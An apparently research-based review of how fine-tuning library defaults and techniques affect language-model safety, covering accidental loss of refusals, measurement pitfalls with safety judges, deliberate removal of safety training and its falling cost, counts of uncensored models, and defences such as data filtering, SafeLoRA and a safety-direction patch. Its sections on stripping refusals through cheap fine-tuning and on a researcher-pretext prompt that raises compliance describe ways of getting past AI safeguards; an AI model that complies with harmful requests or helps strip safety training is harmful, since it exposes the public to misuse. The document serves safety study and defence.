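| ARC (multiple choice) | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

The rate rose in eleven of the sixteen cases and fell in five, but most changes were small. Qwen3 4B, which began with by far the highest rate, usually became safer. The two large increases, both after training on ARC, are probably measurement errors.

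### When a wrong answer counts as a harmful one

After enough training on ARC, where every correct answer is a single letter, the Qwen models often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. A Llama model trained on BoolQ answered "FALSE" to a request for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard classified that response as harmful.

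To detect this problem, Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when another language model finds a text hard to predict. Among the Qwen3 4B checkpoints, those with higher perplexity tended to have higher harmful-response rates. The researchers therefore recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety scores.

A model that answers everything with one letter may still be unsafe, because it may pick the harmful option when someone rewrites a request as a multiple-choice question. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest testing such models in the format they were trained on, which is also how people would use them.

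Judges can also give different results on readable answers because they measure different things. SORRY-Bench's judge checks whether the model complied with the request, while Llama Guard checks whether the exchange is unsafe. In one of Fraser and colleagues' tests, a user asked for insults to use on a relative over politics. The Llama model replied with a harmless remark about the economy, and the Mistral model replied with a list of insults. SORRY-Bench's judge counted both replies as compliance, but a separate toxicity scorer gave the remark 0.04 out of 1 and the insults 0.90.

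In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests with Alpaca, compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates. For the smallest Llama model, further training sometimes moved the two rates in opposite directions, so the model appeared to become safer according to one judge and less safe according to the other.

The choice of test requests can also reverse a result. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses much less often than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more often on another set that contained only requests with clearly harmful intent. Llama Guard judged the responses in both tests.

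Harmful-response rates also vary by chance. When Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on Dolly for four epochs, its rate ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the random seed, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440 with identical data and settings. Part of this variation came from sampling the answers at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's choice of words partly random. One model was given the same hateful request twice. It criticised the user the first time and wrote a racist attack the second time.

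Higher temperature raised the Llama model's average rate but had no visible effect on the Mistral model. Even for Llama, the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with a single run at each temperature could have reached the opposite conclusion. Comparing two learning rates with one run each could mislead in the same way. A five-point difference between two such runs is weak evidence, but a fifty-point difference is probably real.

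### Changing the learning rate

Wang and colleagues ranked the examples in Dolly by how much harm they expected each one to do, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on groups of 1,000 from different parts of the ranking. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the model's harmful-response rate, as judged by Llama Guard 3, was 71.3% after training on the riskiest group, 10.2% after the middle group and 2.6% after the least risky. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the rate after the riskiest group was only 13.9%.

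With the same model and method, cutting the learning rate to a fifth prevented most of the damage from the worst data. Choosing better data helped slightly more. All the examples came from an ordinary public dataset, but a typical user wouldn't gather the riskiest ones into a single run. Wang and colleagues also don't report how much the model learned at each rate, which matters because a learning rate of zero would preserve every refusal but teach the model nothing.

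A more useful comparison is between runs that learn about equally well. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, made several by changing only the learning rate and the batch size. They trained all the weights for two epochs. The next table shows how much each model improved at its new task, and how its average score changed on five other tests, two of which measure safety:

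| Model and new task | Learning rate | Batch size | New task (points) | Other tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 0.00005 | 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 0.00001 | 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 0.00005 | 128 | +22.6 | −25.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 0.000005 | 32 | +18.2 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, general knowledge | 0.0001 | 128 | +4.3 | −24.0 |
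| Llama 3.2 1B, general knowledge | 0.00002 | 16 | +6.2 | −2.7 |

In two of the three pairs, the gentler settings were better on both measures. In the other pair, they scored about four points lower on the new task but avoided a loss of about 24 points on everything else. Joshi and colleagues argue that much of this kind of forgetting comes from the chosen settings. Researchers had attributed it to SFT itself, because SFT trains a model on text that the model didn't write.

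They also tested more learning rates on Qwen2.5 7B. At the highest rate, 0.0001, scores on tests that require free-form answers, including both safety tests, fell by 20 to 49 points, depending on the task and training method. Scores on multiple-choice tests fell by only 3 to 8 points. A user who checks a finished model with a standard multiple-choice benchmark could therefore miss most of the damage.

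In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) offer an explanation of why large steps cause more forgetting. They fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters each and compared runs that had reached the same training loss. The runs with higher learning rates had lost more general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from the original model's. As they made a single update larger, the rotation grew in proportion, but each further increase reduced the loss by less.

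Suppose a small step rotates the representations by 1 degree and lowers the loss by 0.10, while a step twice as large rotates them by 2 degrees and lowers the loss by only 0.15. To lower the loss by 0.30, a model needs either three small steps, which total 3 degrees, or two large ones, which total 4. The model trained with large steps ends up further from where it began, although it has learned the task equally well. Rofin and colleagues tested general abilities, not refusals, but the argument doesn't depend on which ability the model loses.

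Gentle settings can't prevent every loss. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, argue mathematically that the trade-off between safety and new skills has fundamental limits, which depend partly on how similar the data are. One of Joshi and colleagues' own results seems to support this. When they trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions from the US bar exam, the best compromise they found raised its exam score by 23.3 points but lowered its score on a test of refusing harmful prompts from 77.2 to 65.2. When they limited the average loss across all the other tests to three points, SFT raised the exam score by only 7.3 points.

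Scores on the refusal test fell much less for science questions (77.2 to 75.1) and for using software tools (77.2 to 73.8). For those tasks, careful settings preserved nearly all of the model's refusals. For the bar exam, a user would have had to choose between better exam performance and a safer model, whatever the defaults were.

### Epochs, batch size and adapter settings

The evidence on epochs is contradictory. According to Fraser and colleagues, Qi and colleagues saw a small fall in harmful responses between one epoch and five, while Lyu and colleagues saw a general rise with more epochs. In Fraser and colleagues' own runs, the rate of harmful responses rose or stayed at its new high level. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw it rise and then fall, and say the reason for the fall isn't clear.

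Fewer epochs are therefore not reliably safer. If the rise-and-fall pattern is common, a cautious user who stops after one epoch could publish the model when it is close to its least safe. Joshi and colleagues also found that severe forgetting began early in training, so stopping sooner would not have prevented it. It is not clear whether the usual default of three epochs is safe or harmful.

Joshi and colleagues found that, below the learning rate at which forgetting became severe, a batch of 16 generally taught the new task at least as well as larger batches did, without extra forgetting, even though a smaller batch means more updates over a fixed number of epochs. They didn't test batches smaller than 16, and TRL's default on a single graphics card is 8. On a dataset the size of Fraser and colleagues', a default run would make about 5,500 updates over three epochs, whereas their runs made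 about 1,150 over five.

LoRA adds two settings that affect how far a model moves: rank and a multiplier called alpha. The library multiplies the adapter's correction by alpha divided by rank before adding it to the original weights:

new weights = original weights + (alpha / rank) × correction

This factor was 4 in Taraghi and colleagues' main runs, 2 in Wang and colleagues' and 1 in Vishnubhotla and colleagues'. At a given rank, doubling the factor has roughly the same effect early in training as doubling the learning rate. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' learning rate was ten times Taraghi and colleagues' lower one, but only two and a half times as large after multiplying each by its factor. This comparison is still rough because the ranks also differed.

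Rank seems to matter less. Taraghi and colleagues varied it in a smaller experiment and found that rank changed the size of the shifts in safety and fairness but not the overall ordering of the training methods. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried ranks of 16 and 64, with adapters on all the main blocks of weights or only on the query and value blocks. They mostly report averages over these four settings, so their results don't establish which is safest.

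### Where the libraries' values fall

TRL's default learning rate for SFT is 0.00002, less than half the Transformers default that it overrides. TRL uses the same rate whether the user trains all the weights or only an adapter, although Hugging Face recommends about 0.0001 for adapters. Axolotl has no default learning rate, so its users must choose one or copy one from an example.

The next table compares these values with the rates researchers have tested. The last column is for SFT on all the weights and comes from Joshi and colleagues' experiments on several models and tasks. The Axolotl and LLaMA-Factory values date from 2025 and may have changed since.

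| Learning rate | Where users meet it | Harmful responses after adapter training | Change in other abilities after training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | TRL default for DPO | Not tested | Not tested |
| 0.00001 | TRL advice for DPO adapters | 13.9% after the riskiest data (Wang and colleagues) | Between −1 and +1 points |
| 0.00002 | TRL default for SFT | Small, mixed changes (Taraghi and colleagues); large rises, perhaps in base models (Fraser and colleagues) | −3 to −4 points |
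| 0.00005 | LLaMA-Factory default | 2.6% to 71.3%, depending on the data (Wang and colleagues) | −10 to −33 points |
| 0.0001 | TRL advice for SFT adapters; LLaMA-Factory examples | Not tested | −21 to −24 points |
| 0.0002 | Unsloth advice; Axolotl examples for adapters | Early rise, then mostly near or below the starting rate (Vishnubhotla and colleagues) | Not tested |
| 0.001 | None of the four libraries | No consistent effect, after removal of broken models (Taraghi and colleagues) | Not tested |

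The table suggests that the default matters a great deal for people who train all the weights. TRL's value is in a range where the measured losses were small, while LLaMA-Factory's is in one where Joshi and colleagues repeatedly found severe forgetting, although their worst results also involved large batches. Nearly all of these figures are averages over many abilities, so the effect on refusals alone could be larger or smaller.

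The column for adapters has no such pattern. Unsloth recommends a learning rate ten times TRL's default, yet models trained at that rate mostly ended up about as safe as they began. The worst result came at a quarter of Unsloth's rate, with examples that Wang and colleagues had selected for their expected harm. The data and starting model can evidently matter more than a large difference in learning rate. Most hobbyists train adapters, so the evidence that defaults change model behaviour is weaker for them.

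A direct test would fine-tune one chat model on one ordinary dataset at each learning rate in the table, with several seeds, and compare refusals among runs that had learned the task equally well. Joshi and colleagues came closest but didn't train adapters.

Users can't rely on the training log to detect the problem. Joshi and colleagues recorded the training loss and several measures of how far the weights had moved, and found no noticeable differences between runs with severe forgetting and those without. This fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which the direction of the movement matters as well as the distance. Only testing the model's abilities directly revealed the forgetting reliably, and the libraries leave even ordinary evaluation off by default.

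## How libraries lower the cost of removing safety training

Fine-tuning sometimes weakens a model's refusals by accident, but some people remove safety training on purpose. They need much the same hardware and software as anyone else who modifies a model, so anything that makes training cheaper also makes removing safety training cheaper.

### Hardware, time, money and skill

Hardware costs have fallen mainly because training now needs far less memory. When a user trains all of a model's weights, the graphics card has to hold four numbers for every parameter: the weight itself, its gradient, and two running averages that TRL's default optimiser, AdamW, keeps. According to Hugging Face, the DPO trainer loads a model at 32-bit precision if the user gives only its name, as in the quick start. Each number then takes up four bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs

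8 billion × 4 numbers × 4 bytes = 128 GB

This is several times the memory of a gaming card. With an adapter, the frozen original weights need no gradients or running averages, and quantisation can shrink them from 32 bits each to, for example, 4. The table assumes an adapter with 40 million parameters:

| What the user trains | Original weights | Their gradients and averages | Adapter, with its gradients and averages | Total |
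|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, at 32 bits | 32 GB | 96 GB | – | 128 GB |
| Adapter on a 32-bit model | 32 GB | – | 0.6 GB | 32.6 GB |
| Adapter on a 16-bit model | 16 GB | – | 0.6 GB | 16.6 GB |
| Adapter on a 4-bit model | 4 GB | – | 0.6 GB | 4.6 GB |

The adapter saves about 95 GB and quantisation another 28 GB. The totals leave out the intermediate results of each calculation, which can add several gigabytes if the examples are long, but the setup in the last row still fits on many home computers. TRL trains all the weights unless the user asks for an adapter, so none of this saving comes from a default. But of the nine libraries that Hugging Face compared in March 2026, eight supported adapters and five also supported quantised ones.

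Training time has fallen partly because of faster kernels, the small programs that carry out the heaviest calculations on a graphics card. According to Hugging Face, Unsloth trains models up to twice as fast with up to 70% less memory, and Liger Kernel, a collection of such programs, raises speed on several cards by 20% and cuts memory use by 60%. These are the projects' own figures, and Unsloth's are best cases. The percentages can't be applied directly to the table, because much of the saving is in intermediate results, which the table leaves out.

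The price depends mostly on which cards the job needs and how long it runs, since people without a suitable card can rent one by the hour. Suppose a job needs two large cards for ten hours at $3 an hour each, or $60 in total. If an adapter lets it run on one small card at $0.50 an hour, and faster kernels halve the time to five hours, it costs $2.50.

The reduction in the skill required is harder to measure but may matter most to beginners. Ready-made scripts replace code that users would otherwise write and debug, and hosted notebooks let them run the scripts from a browser on someone else's graphics card, without installing anything. Hugging Face rates the setup effort as low for TRL, LLaMA-Factory and torchtune, and very high for veRL. It also plans to have TRL print specific warnings during training that beginners could act on immediately, such as a suggestion to lower the learning rate.

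All of these savings are the same whether the data teach a model legal drafting or compliance with harmful requests.

### How long safety training lasts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reports that basic techniques can "cheaply remove trained-in refusal behaviour" from open-weight models. In its tests, experts defeated the safeguards of open-weight models much faster than those of the best-defended closed models, but about as fast as those of some less well-defended closed models. The difference between open and closed models therefore depends partly on how much effort each company puts into its defences.

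In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey by researchers from universities, companies and government, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome. At present, removing them is not burdensome. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, cites a team that used 2024 technology to remove most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200.

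Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assessed what an attacker could do by training it further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to refuse almost no unsafe requests while preserving its general abilities. OpenAI therefore based its case for release on what the model could do without its refusals.

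They then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Overall it performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added little. They had not given the rival models the same extra training, so the comparison may overstate what gpt-oss added.

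That conclusion applies to the models of mid-2025, and open-weight models have since become much more capable. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026. The model completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. As open-weight models improve, removing their safety training could enable more serious harm.

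Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025 and found that only OpenAI's described tests in which someone deliberately tried to train the safeguards away. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

### How many modified models there are

Three studies have counted models on Hugging Face's repository whose publishers removed or weakened the safety training. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories by searching for words that publishers use for such models. The newest count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and used a language model to sort the search results. It found 12,360 repositories:

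| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original modified models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of them | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Datasets | 178 |

The three totals don't form a trend, because the studies used different definitions and periods. Keyword searches can also overcount or undercount models whose safety training was removed. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone removed safety training. All such searches can miss models whose publishers don't advertise the change, and they miss most models that lost their refusals by accident.

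By any of these counts, these models are a small share of those hosted. The 12,360 repositories would be less than 1% of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues analysed in 2025, and the number of hosted models has grown since. But the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Only 7.9% had more than 10,000 downloads, so a small minority must account for most of the total.

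It is hard to tell how many people those downloads represent, and harder to learn what they do with the models. People run the models on their own computers, where the developers can't monitor them, as the US public radio station WYSU (2026) points out. Published software shows some of these uses. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend a modified model, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. The others could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

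Removing safety training makes models much more likely to comply with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj found that 20 modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones. In a test of 27 models on requests related to terrorism, *Guardrails Under Test* reports compliance rates of 89% and 100% for the two whose safety training had been deliberately removed. These figures measure willingness to comply, so a model that gives useless instructions still counts as complying.

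Models can also comply with harmful requests when their safety training is intact. In the same test, compliance across the models rose from 17% to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher instead of stating a harmful purpose.

### How much difference the libraries make

Some people argue that libraries have turned removing safety training from an expert task into a routine one. The best evidence that easier software leads to more modified models comes from a tool built specifically for removing refusals, which is a different kind of program from a training library. The tool was released in late 2025 and greatly reduced the skill required. According to 10a Labs, about 89 original modified models appeared each month before the release and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

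The underlying research was public well before the tool came out, yet production almost quadrupled after someone packaged it. This also weakens a common defence of the libraries, that the knowledge is public anyway. But the episode gives little reason to blame general-purpose training libraries for the recent growth, since the specialised tool accounted for 54% of new original models in early 2026.

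More modified models didn't clearly lead to more use. New GitHub projects built on them rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, before the specialised tool existed, and 10a Labs links it to easier ways of installing and running models. If that is right, use depends more on how easy modified models are to run than on how easy they are to make.

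A second defence is that anyone could rewrite the code. This is true of the simpler parts, such as the DPO loss, which is one line of mathematics, but fast kernels and quantised training are harder to write well. Even so, a maintainer who deleted a feature would hardly slow down a determined user, who could keep the current open-source version or switch to one of several rival libraries with the same features.

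Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, now make rewriting even easier. They can produce a training script for someone who has never written one, so people depend less on libraries to make up for missing skill than they did in 2023. Libraries are still useful because agents work faster when they can call reliable software. Hugging Face expects agents to use TRL and intends its new warnings partly for them. Agents and libraries therefore lower the skill barrier together, and their effects would be hard to separate.

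The remaining defence is that releasing the weights is the decisive step. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while removing its safety training costs a few hundred or less. Without the weights, none of the memory savings in the table would help. Researchers have, however, removed safety behaviour from a closed model for a few dollars through a paid fine-tuning service, though the company running such a service can inspect the data and withdraw access.

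Later costs still matter even though the release is necessary, because they can affect how many people act. Copying reduces their importance much more than the need for a release does, since once one person has published a modified model, everyone else can download it without training anything. If the work costs $200 and 1,000 people use the result, the cost is 20 cents per person, and a library that halves it saves 10 cents per person.

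Lower training costs should matter more to someone who wants to modify a model before anyone else has. But this advantage may not last long. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that people have removed the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release.

Very large models are a partial exception, because they are still too large for home computers. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 1,400 GB before training begins. *Guardrails Under Test* calls this a logistics barrier rather than a safety property, since one company with enough hardware could offer a modified version to anyone with an account.

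General-purpose libraries probably do little today to help people who deliberately remove safety training, although they may have helped more when there were fewer alternatives. Their defaults help even less, because someone who sets out to remove refusals has already decided how the model should behave and will change any setting that gets in the way. Defaults have more influence on people who never meant to affect safety.

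### Safeguards built into the weights

A user can switch off a filter that runs alongside an open-weight model, so researchers have tried two main ways of building protection into the weights.

One defense is to train the finished model to resist later changes. Casper and colleagues report that the inventors of such methods often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but that in other researchers' tests even the best methods fail after several hundred training steps. The gap is smaller than it looks, because one step usually covers several examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps use 4,800 examples. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that people can undo current methods within minutes.

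The other way is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data without text related to biological threats. They searched every document for suspicious terms and, in the strictest version, removed all those containing at least two, which was 8.4% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

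They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. In a test more relevant to ordinary users, further training on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly disabled one of the added defences but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

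The UK AI Security Institute considers data filtering one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with audits that give outside testers full access. It calls its ratings best guesses, and its staff worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so this isn't an independent endorsement.

Filtering training data can keep a model from learning specialised facts, but O'Brien and colleagues found no similarly lasting benefit in models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. They suspect that tendencies such as complying with harmful requests don't depend on precise knowledge from a small set of documents. A filtered model that loses its refusals would therefore comply as readily as any other, but it would know less about the filtered subject. It could still use dangerous information that someone supplied, for instance through a search tool, although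 that person could then read the information directly.

The results also depend on how thoroughly developers filter. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text in several biology datasets for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction, and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. This is only weak evidence against filtering, because about half the text in those datasets remained and the two models differ in many other ways.

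Even 10,000 steps is a modest obstacle. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues' tests took about 17 hours on two data-centre cards, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per card per hour. They point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

Good training data may be harder to obtain. The biology dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to create, even though they were only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. If data are the bottleneck, cheaper training hardly lowers the total cost of restoring what a developer has filtered out. But Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether the need for data is a serious barrier.

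How durable a safeguard appears depends on how researchers test it. An attack has many settings, including the learning rate, the number of steps and the choice of data, and a safeguard that survives one combination can fail under another. If a safeguard survives 19 of 20 combinations, its average result looks excellent, but an attacker can still defeat it with the twentieth, so such tests can prove that a safeguard is weak but not that it is strong.

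The design of a test also affects how much knowledge a model appears to have. On the original biology test, which has four options per question, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model evaluates each answer separately. One type of attack appeared to restore the filtered models' knowledge in the multiple-choice version but failed in the other, perhaps because it had trained them to exploit the multiple-choice format.

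Testing a safeguard at a library's default settings could still be useful. If the safeguard survived fine-tuning on ordinary data at TRL's defaults, users who kept those defaults would be less likely to remove it by accident. Passing this test would be weak evidence of protection against someone willing to try other settings.

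## What libraries could change and who is responsible

Libraries can do little about people who remove safety training on purpose, but they could help users who remove it by accident. Most directly, a library could test each model before and after fine-tuning and report how often the model answers harmful requests.

### A safety test before and after training

TRL's DPO trainer runs no evaluation unless the user supplies a second dataset, and the quick start doesn't include one. Supplying one wouldn't reveal a loss of refusals. Hugging Face requires the evaluation data to have the same format as the training data, so the trainer would only compute its usual loss and accuracy on more pairs of answers. Measuring refusals requires the model to answer harmful requests and a judge to classify its answers. Users could add this test through callbacks, which are pieces of their own code that the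 trainer runs at set points in training.

The tests would take little computing. Running the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench twice, with answers of 200 tokens, would generate 176,000 tokens, less than 2% of the tokens in a fine-tuning run of 10 million. Generating a token takes longer than training on one, though. A judge with 8 billion parameters also takes up 16 GB at 16-bit precision, so on a GPU with little memory, the library would have to unload the trained model before loading the judge.

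A test of this size would detect only fairly large changes. If a model answers 5% of harmful requests, the difference between two tests of 440 requests each has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. A rise to 8% would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. With 100 requests, the rate would have to reach about 11%.

Nobody seems to have measured whether a built-in safety test leads users to publish safer models. TRL's maintainers once added a "Judge" feature for evaluating model outputs, but Hugging Face says it "was never really used" because its design didn't match how people approached evaluation. An optional safety test could also go unused. A test that runs by default wouldn't require users to look for it, though they could still ignore the result.

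AlignTune, a toolkit by Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) that runs on top of TRL and Unsloth, comes closer. They built it partly because TRL users have to assemble their own evaluation. It comes with standard benchmarks and 43 reward functions, including some for safety, toxicity and harmlessness. But users have to select the safety rewards, and the evaluation metrics listed in the paper measure things like accuracy and fluency, not refusals. Lyngkhoi and colleagues trained two financial assistants and scored them by how closely their answers resembled reference answers.

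The best objection to a default test is that it could give false assurance. A user who sees 5% before training and 5% after may conclude that the model is safe, but the test covers one prompt format and probably one language, and the model can be much less safe in another format. Automatic judges also make mistakes, especially with models trained to give very short answers. The library could reduce this risk by reporting the format, the judge and the number of requests next to the result.

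Before a release, maintainers could also test the default settings by using them to fine-tune a few chat models on harmless data, then publish how often each model gives harmful responses. Testing two models on three datasets with three random seeds would take 18 runs per trainer. These tests wouldn't protect a user with unusual data, but they would show if a new default generally made models less safe.

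### Warnings and model cards

In March 2026 Hugging Face gave three examples of warnings it plans to have TRL print during training. The first is a suggestion to raise the batch size from 4 to 16 when only 34% of the graphics card's memory is in use. The second appears when all the answers in a GRPO group get nearly the same reward, which leaves the model little to learn from. The third is a suggestion to lower the learning rate when 43% of updates fall outside the clipping range. All three are about whether training works well, but following the first could also change the finished model, because quadrupling the batch size cuts the number of updates to a quarter over the same number of epochs.

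Hugging Face also wants TRL to detect when a model is "drifting off-distribution". That will be difficult in a default GRPO run, which doesn't measure drift, and in Joshi and colleagues' experiments severe forgetting wasn't clearly visible in the training logs.

Warnings about the user's configuration seem more promising. The library could warn someone who is about to train a chat model on plain text without the model's usual chat markers, or to train all the weights at a learning rate that has caused severe forgetting in experiments. Such warnings need only a few lines of code and don't alter the run, but their effect on refusals is untested. The main objection is that people learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong. For adapters, the evidence on learning rates is too mixed to choose a good threshold for a warning.

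Libraries already write model cards automatically, so they could add a safety field with the harmful-response rates before and after training. If the user hadn't run a test, the library would enter "not tested", so people choosing a model would at least see the omission.

A written safety note would be a poor substitute for a numerical test result. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested public fine-tuned models with and without safety notes on their cards. In both groups, some models had barely changed in how they handled harmful or harmless requests, while others had changed sharply. A field for numbers also has weaknesses, because a publisher can enter a false figure and readers may get used to seeing "not tested" everywhere.

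### Safety data and gentler learning rates

Mixing refusals into the training data prevented most of the harmful responses in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, although some disguised requests still produced them. The added examples made each pass through the data about a third longer.

As a default, this would be the most intrusive change, because the library would alter the user's data. Somebody would have to decide which requests the model should refuse. A model for nurses may need to discuss overdoses, and one for security engineers has to explain attacks. Meta's experience with Llama 2's safety prompt suggests that users would object to needless refusals.

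The library could avoid some of this by having the starting model respond to the harmful requests before training, then mixing those responses into the training data. Training would then preserve the original developer's choices instead of adding the maintainers' own. This method would also preserve any needless refusals, and it wouldn't help someone who starts from a base model.

Lower default learning rates are the only one of these changes that TRL has already partly made, since its default for SFT is low. Joshi and colleagues' results support lower rates when training all the weights, because gentler settings prevented most of the forgetting with little downside. The case is weaker for adapters, and if the default rate is too low, users may copy a much higher one from a tutorial.

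### SafeLoRA

SafeLoRA corrects an adapter after training. It needs the base model and the chat model built from it. Subtracting the base model's weights from the chat model's gives a rough record of what post-training changed, including the safety training. For each block of weights, SafeLoRA finds the projection of the adapter's update, which is the part that lies along this difference. If the update and its projection are too dissimilar, SafeLoRA replaces the update with the projection.

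Suppose that the difference between the two models points east, and that the adapter moves the weights 1 unit east and 3 units north. The projection is the 1 unit east. The cosine of the angle between the two, a common measure of similarity, is

1 / √(1² + 3²) ≈ 0.32

With a threshold of 0.5, SafeLoRA would discard the movement north. If that movement contained most of what the model had learned about its new task, the model would lose that too.

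Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried SafeLoRA on four chat models and four tasks. They trained with TRL but took the SafeLoRA code from IBM's repository. These are some of their results, using the checkpoint with the best task accuracy for each method:

| Model and training data | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Harmful responses, LoRA | Harmful responses, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
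| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | 76.8% | 81.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Science10k | 55.4% | 47.4% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Science10k | 74.1% | 69.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, Science10k | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BoolQ | 90.8% | 90.7% | 7.8% | 10.0% |

Across the sixteen combinations, the harmful-response rate fell by more than a percentage point in ten and rose by more than a point in four. Accuracy fell in eleven, usually only slightly. The two largest safety improvements came after training on ARC, where the judge had misclassified many single-letter answers as harmful, so these improvements may partly reflect more readable answers.

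Choosing the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint instead of the most accurate one can sacrifice much of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, it lowered the harmful-response rate to 2.5% but kept only about a sixth of the improvement in mathematics. For Qwen3 8B on Science10k, even the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint was less accurate and slightly less safe than ordinary LoRA. These results make SafeLoRA hard to recommend as a default, though it could be a useful option for people who test the result. It also can't help when a developer has released only the chat model.

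### A patch for other people's models

Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter (SDA) is meant for organisations that download a fine-tuned model without knowing how its publisher trained it. To make the patch, they give the original chat model harmful and harmless prompts and record its internal state just before it answers. In each layer, they subtract the average state for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, v. The patch then changes certain blocks of weights, W, by

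ΔW = λ × v × (vᵀW)

The term in brackets is the component of the block's output along v. With λ at 0.2, the patch increases that component by 20% and leaves the rest unchanged. Roughly, if the model already represents a request as harmful, the patch strengthens that representation.

The patch is a LoRA adapter of rank 1, which users can attach or remove with PEFT. Finding the direction for a small model takes one or two minutes on a single data-centre card, and the same patch fits every model fine-tuned from the same chat model. Han and Takahashi tested their main version on twenty models from four families, with more than 12,000 prompts from 15 public benchmarks. The table gives average scores out of 100 before and after the patch. Higher is better in every column:

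| Family | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (8 models) | 50.9 → 59.3 | 56.1 → 59.1 | 30.0 → 27.9 | 7.3 → 7.3 | 36.1 → 38.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (4 models) | 64.7 → 68.2 | 60.1 → 69.0 | 26.3 → 24.4 | 22.0 → 22.6 | 43.3 → 46.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (4 models) | 66.0 → 67.2 | 66.6 → 70.5 | 31.3 → 26.9 | 23.1 → 24.7 | 46.7 → 47.3 |
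| Qwen3.5 27B (4 models) | 52.7 → 58.3 | 66.6 → 69.6 | 41.1 → 33.5 | 43.0 → 40.5 | 50.8 → 50.5 |

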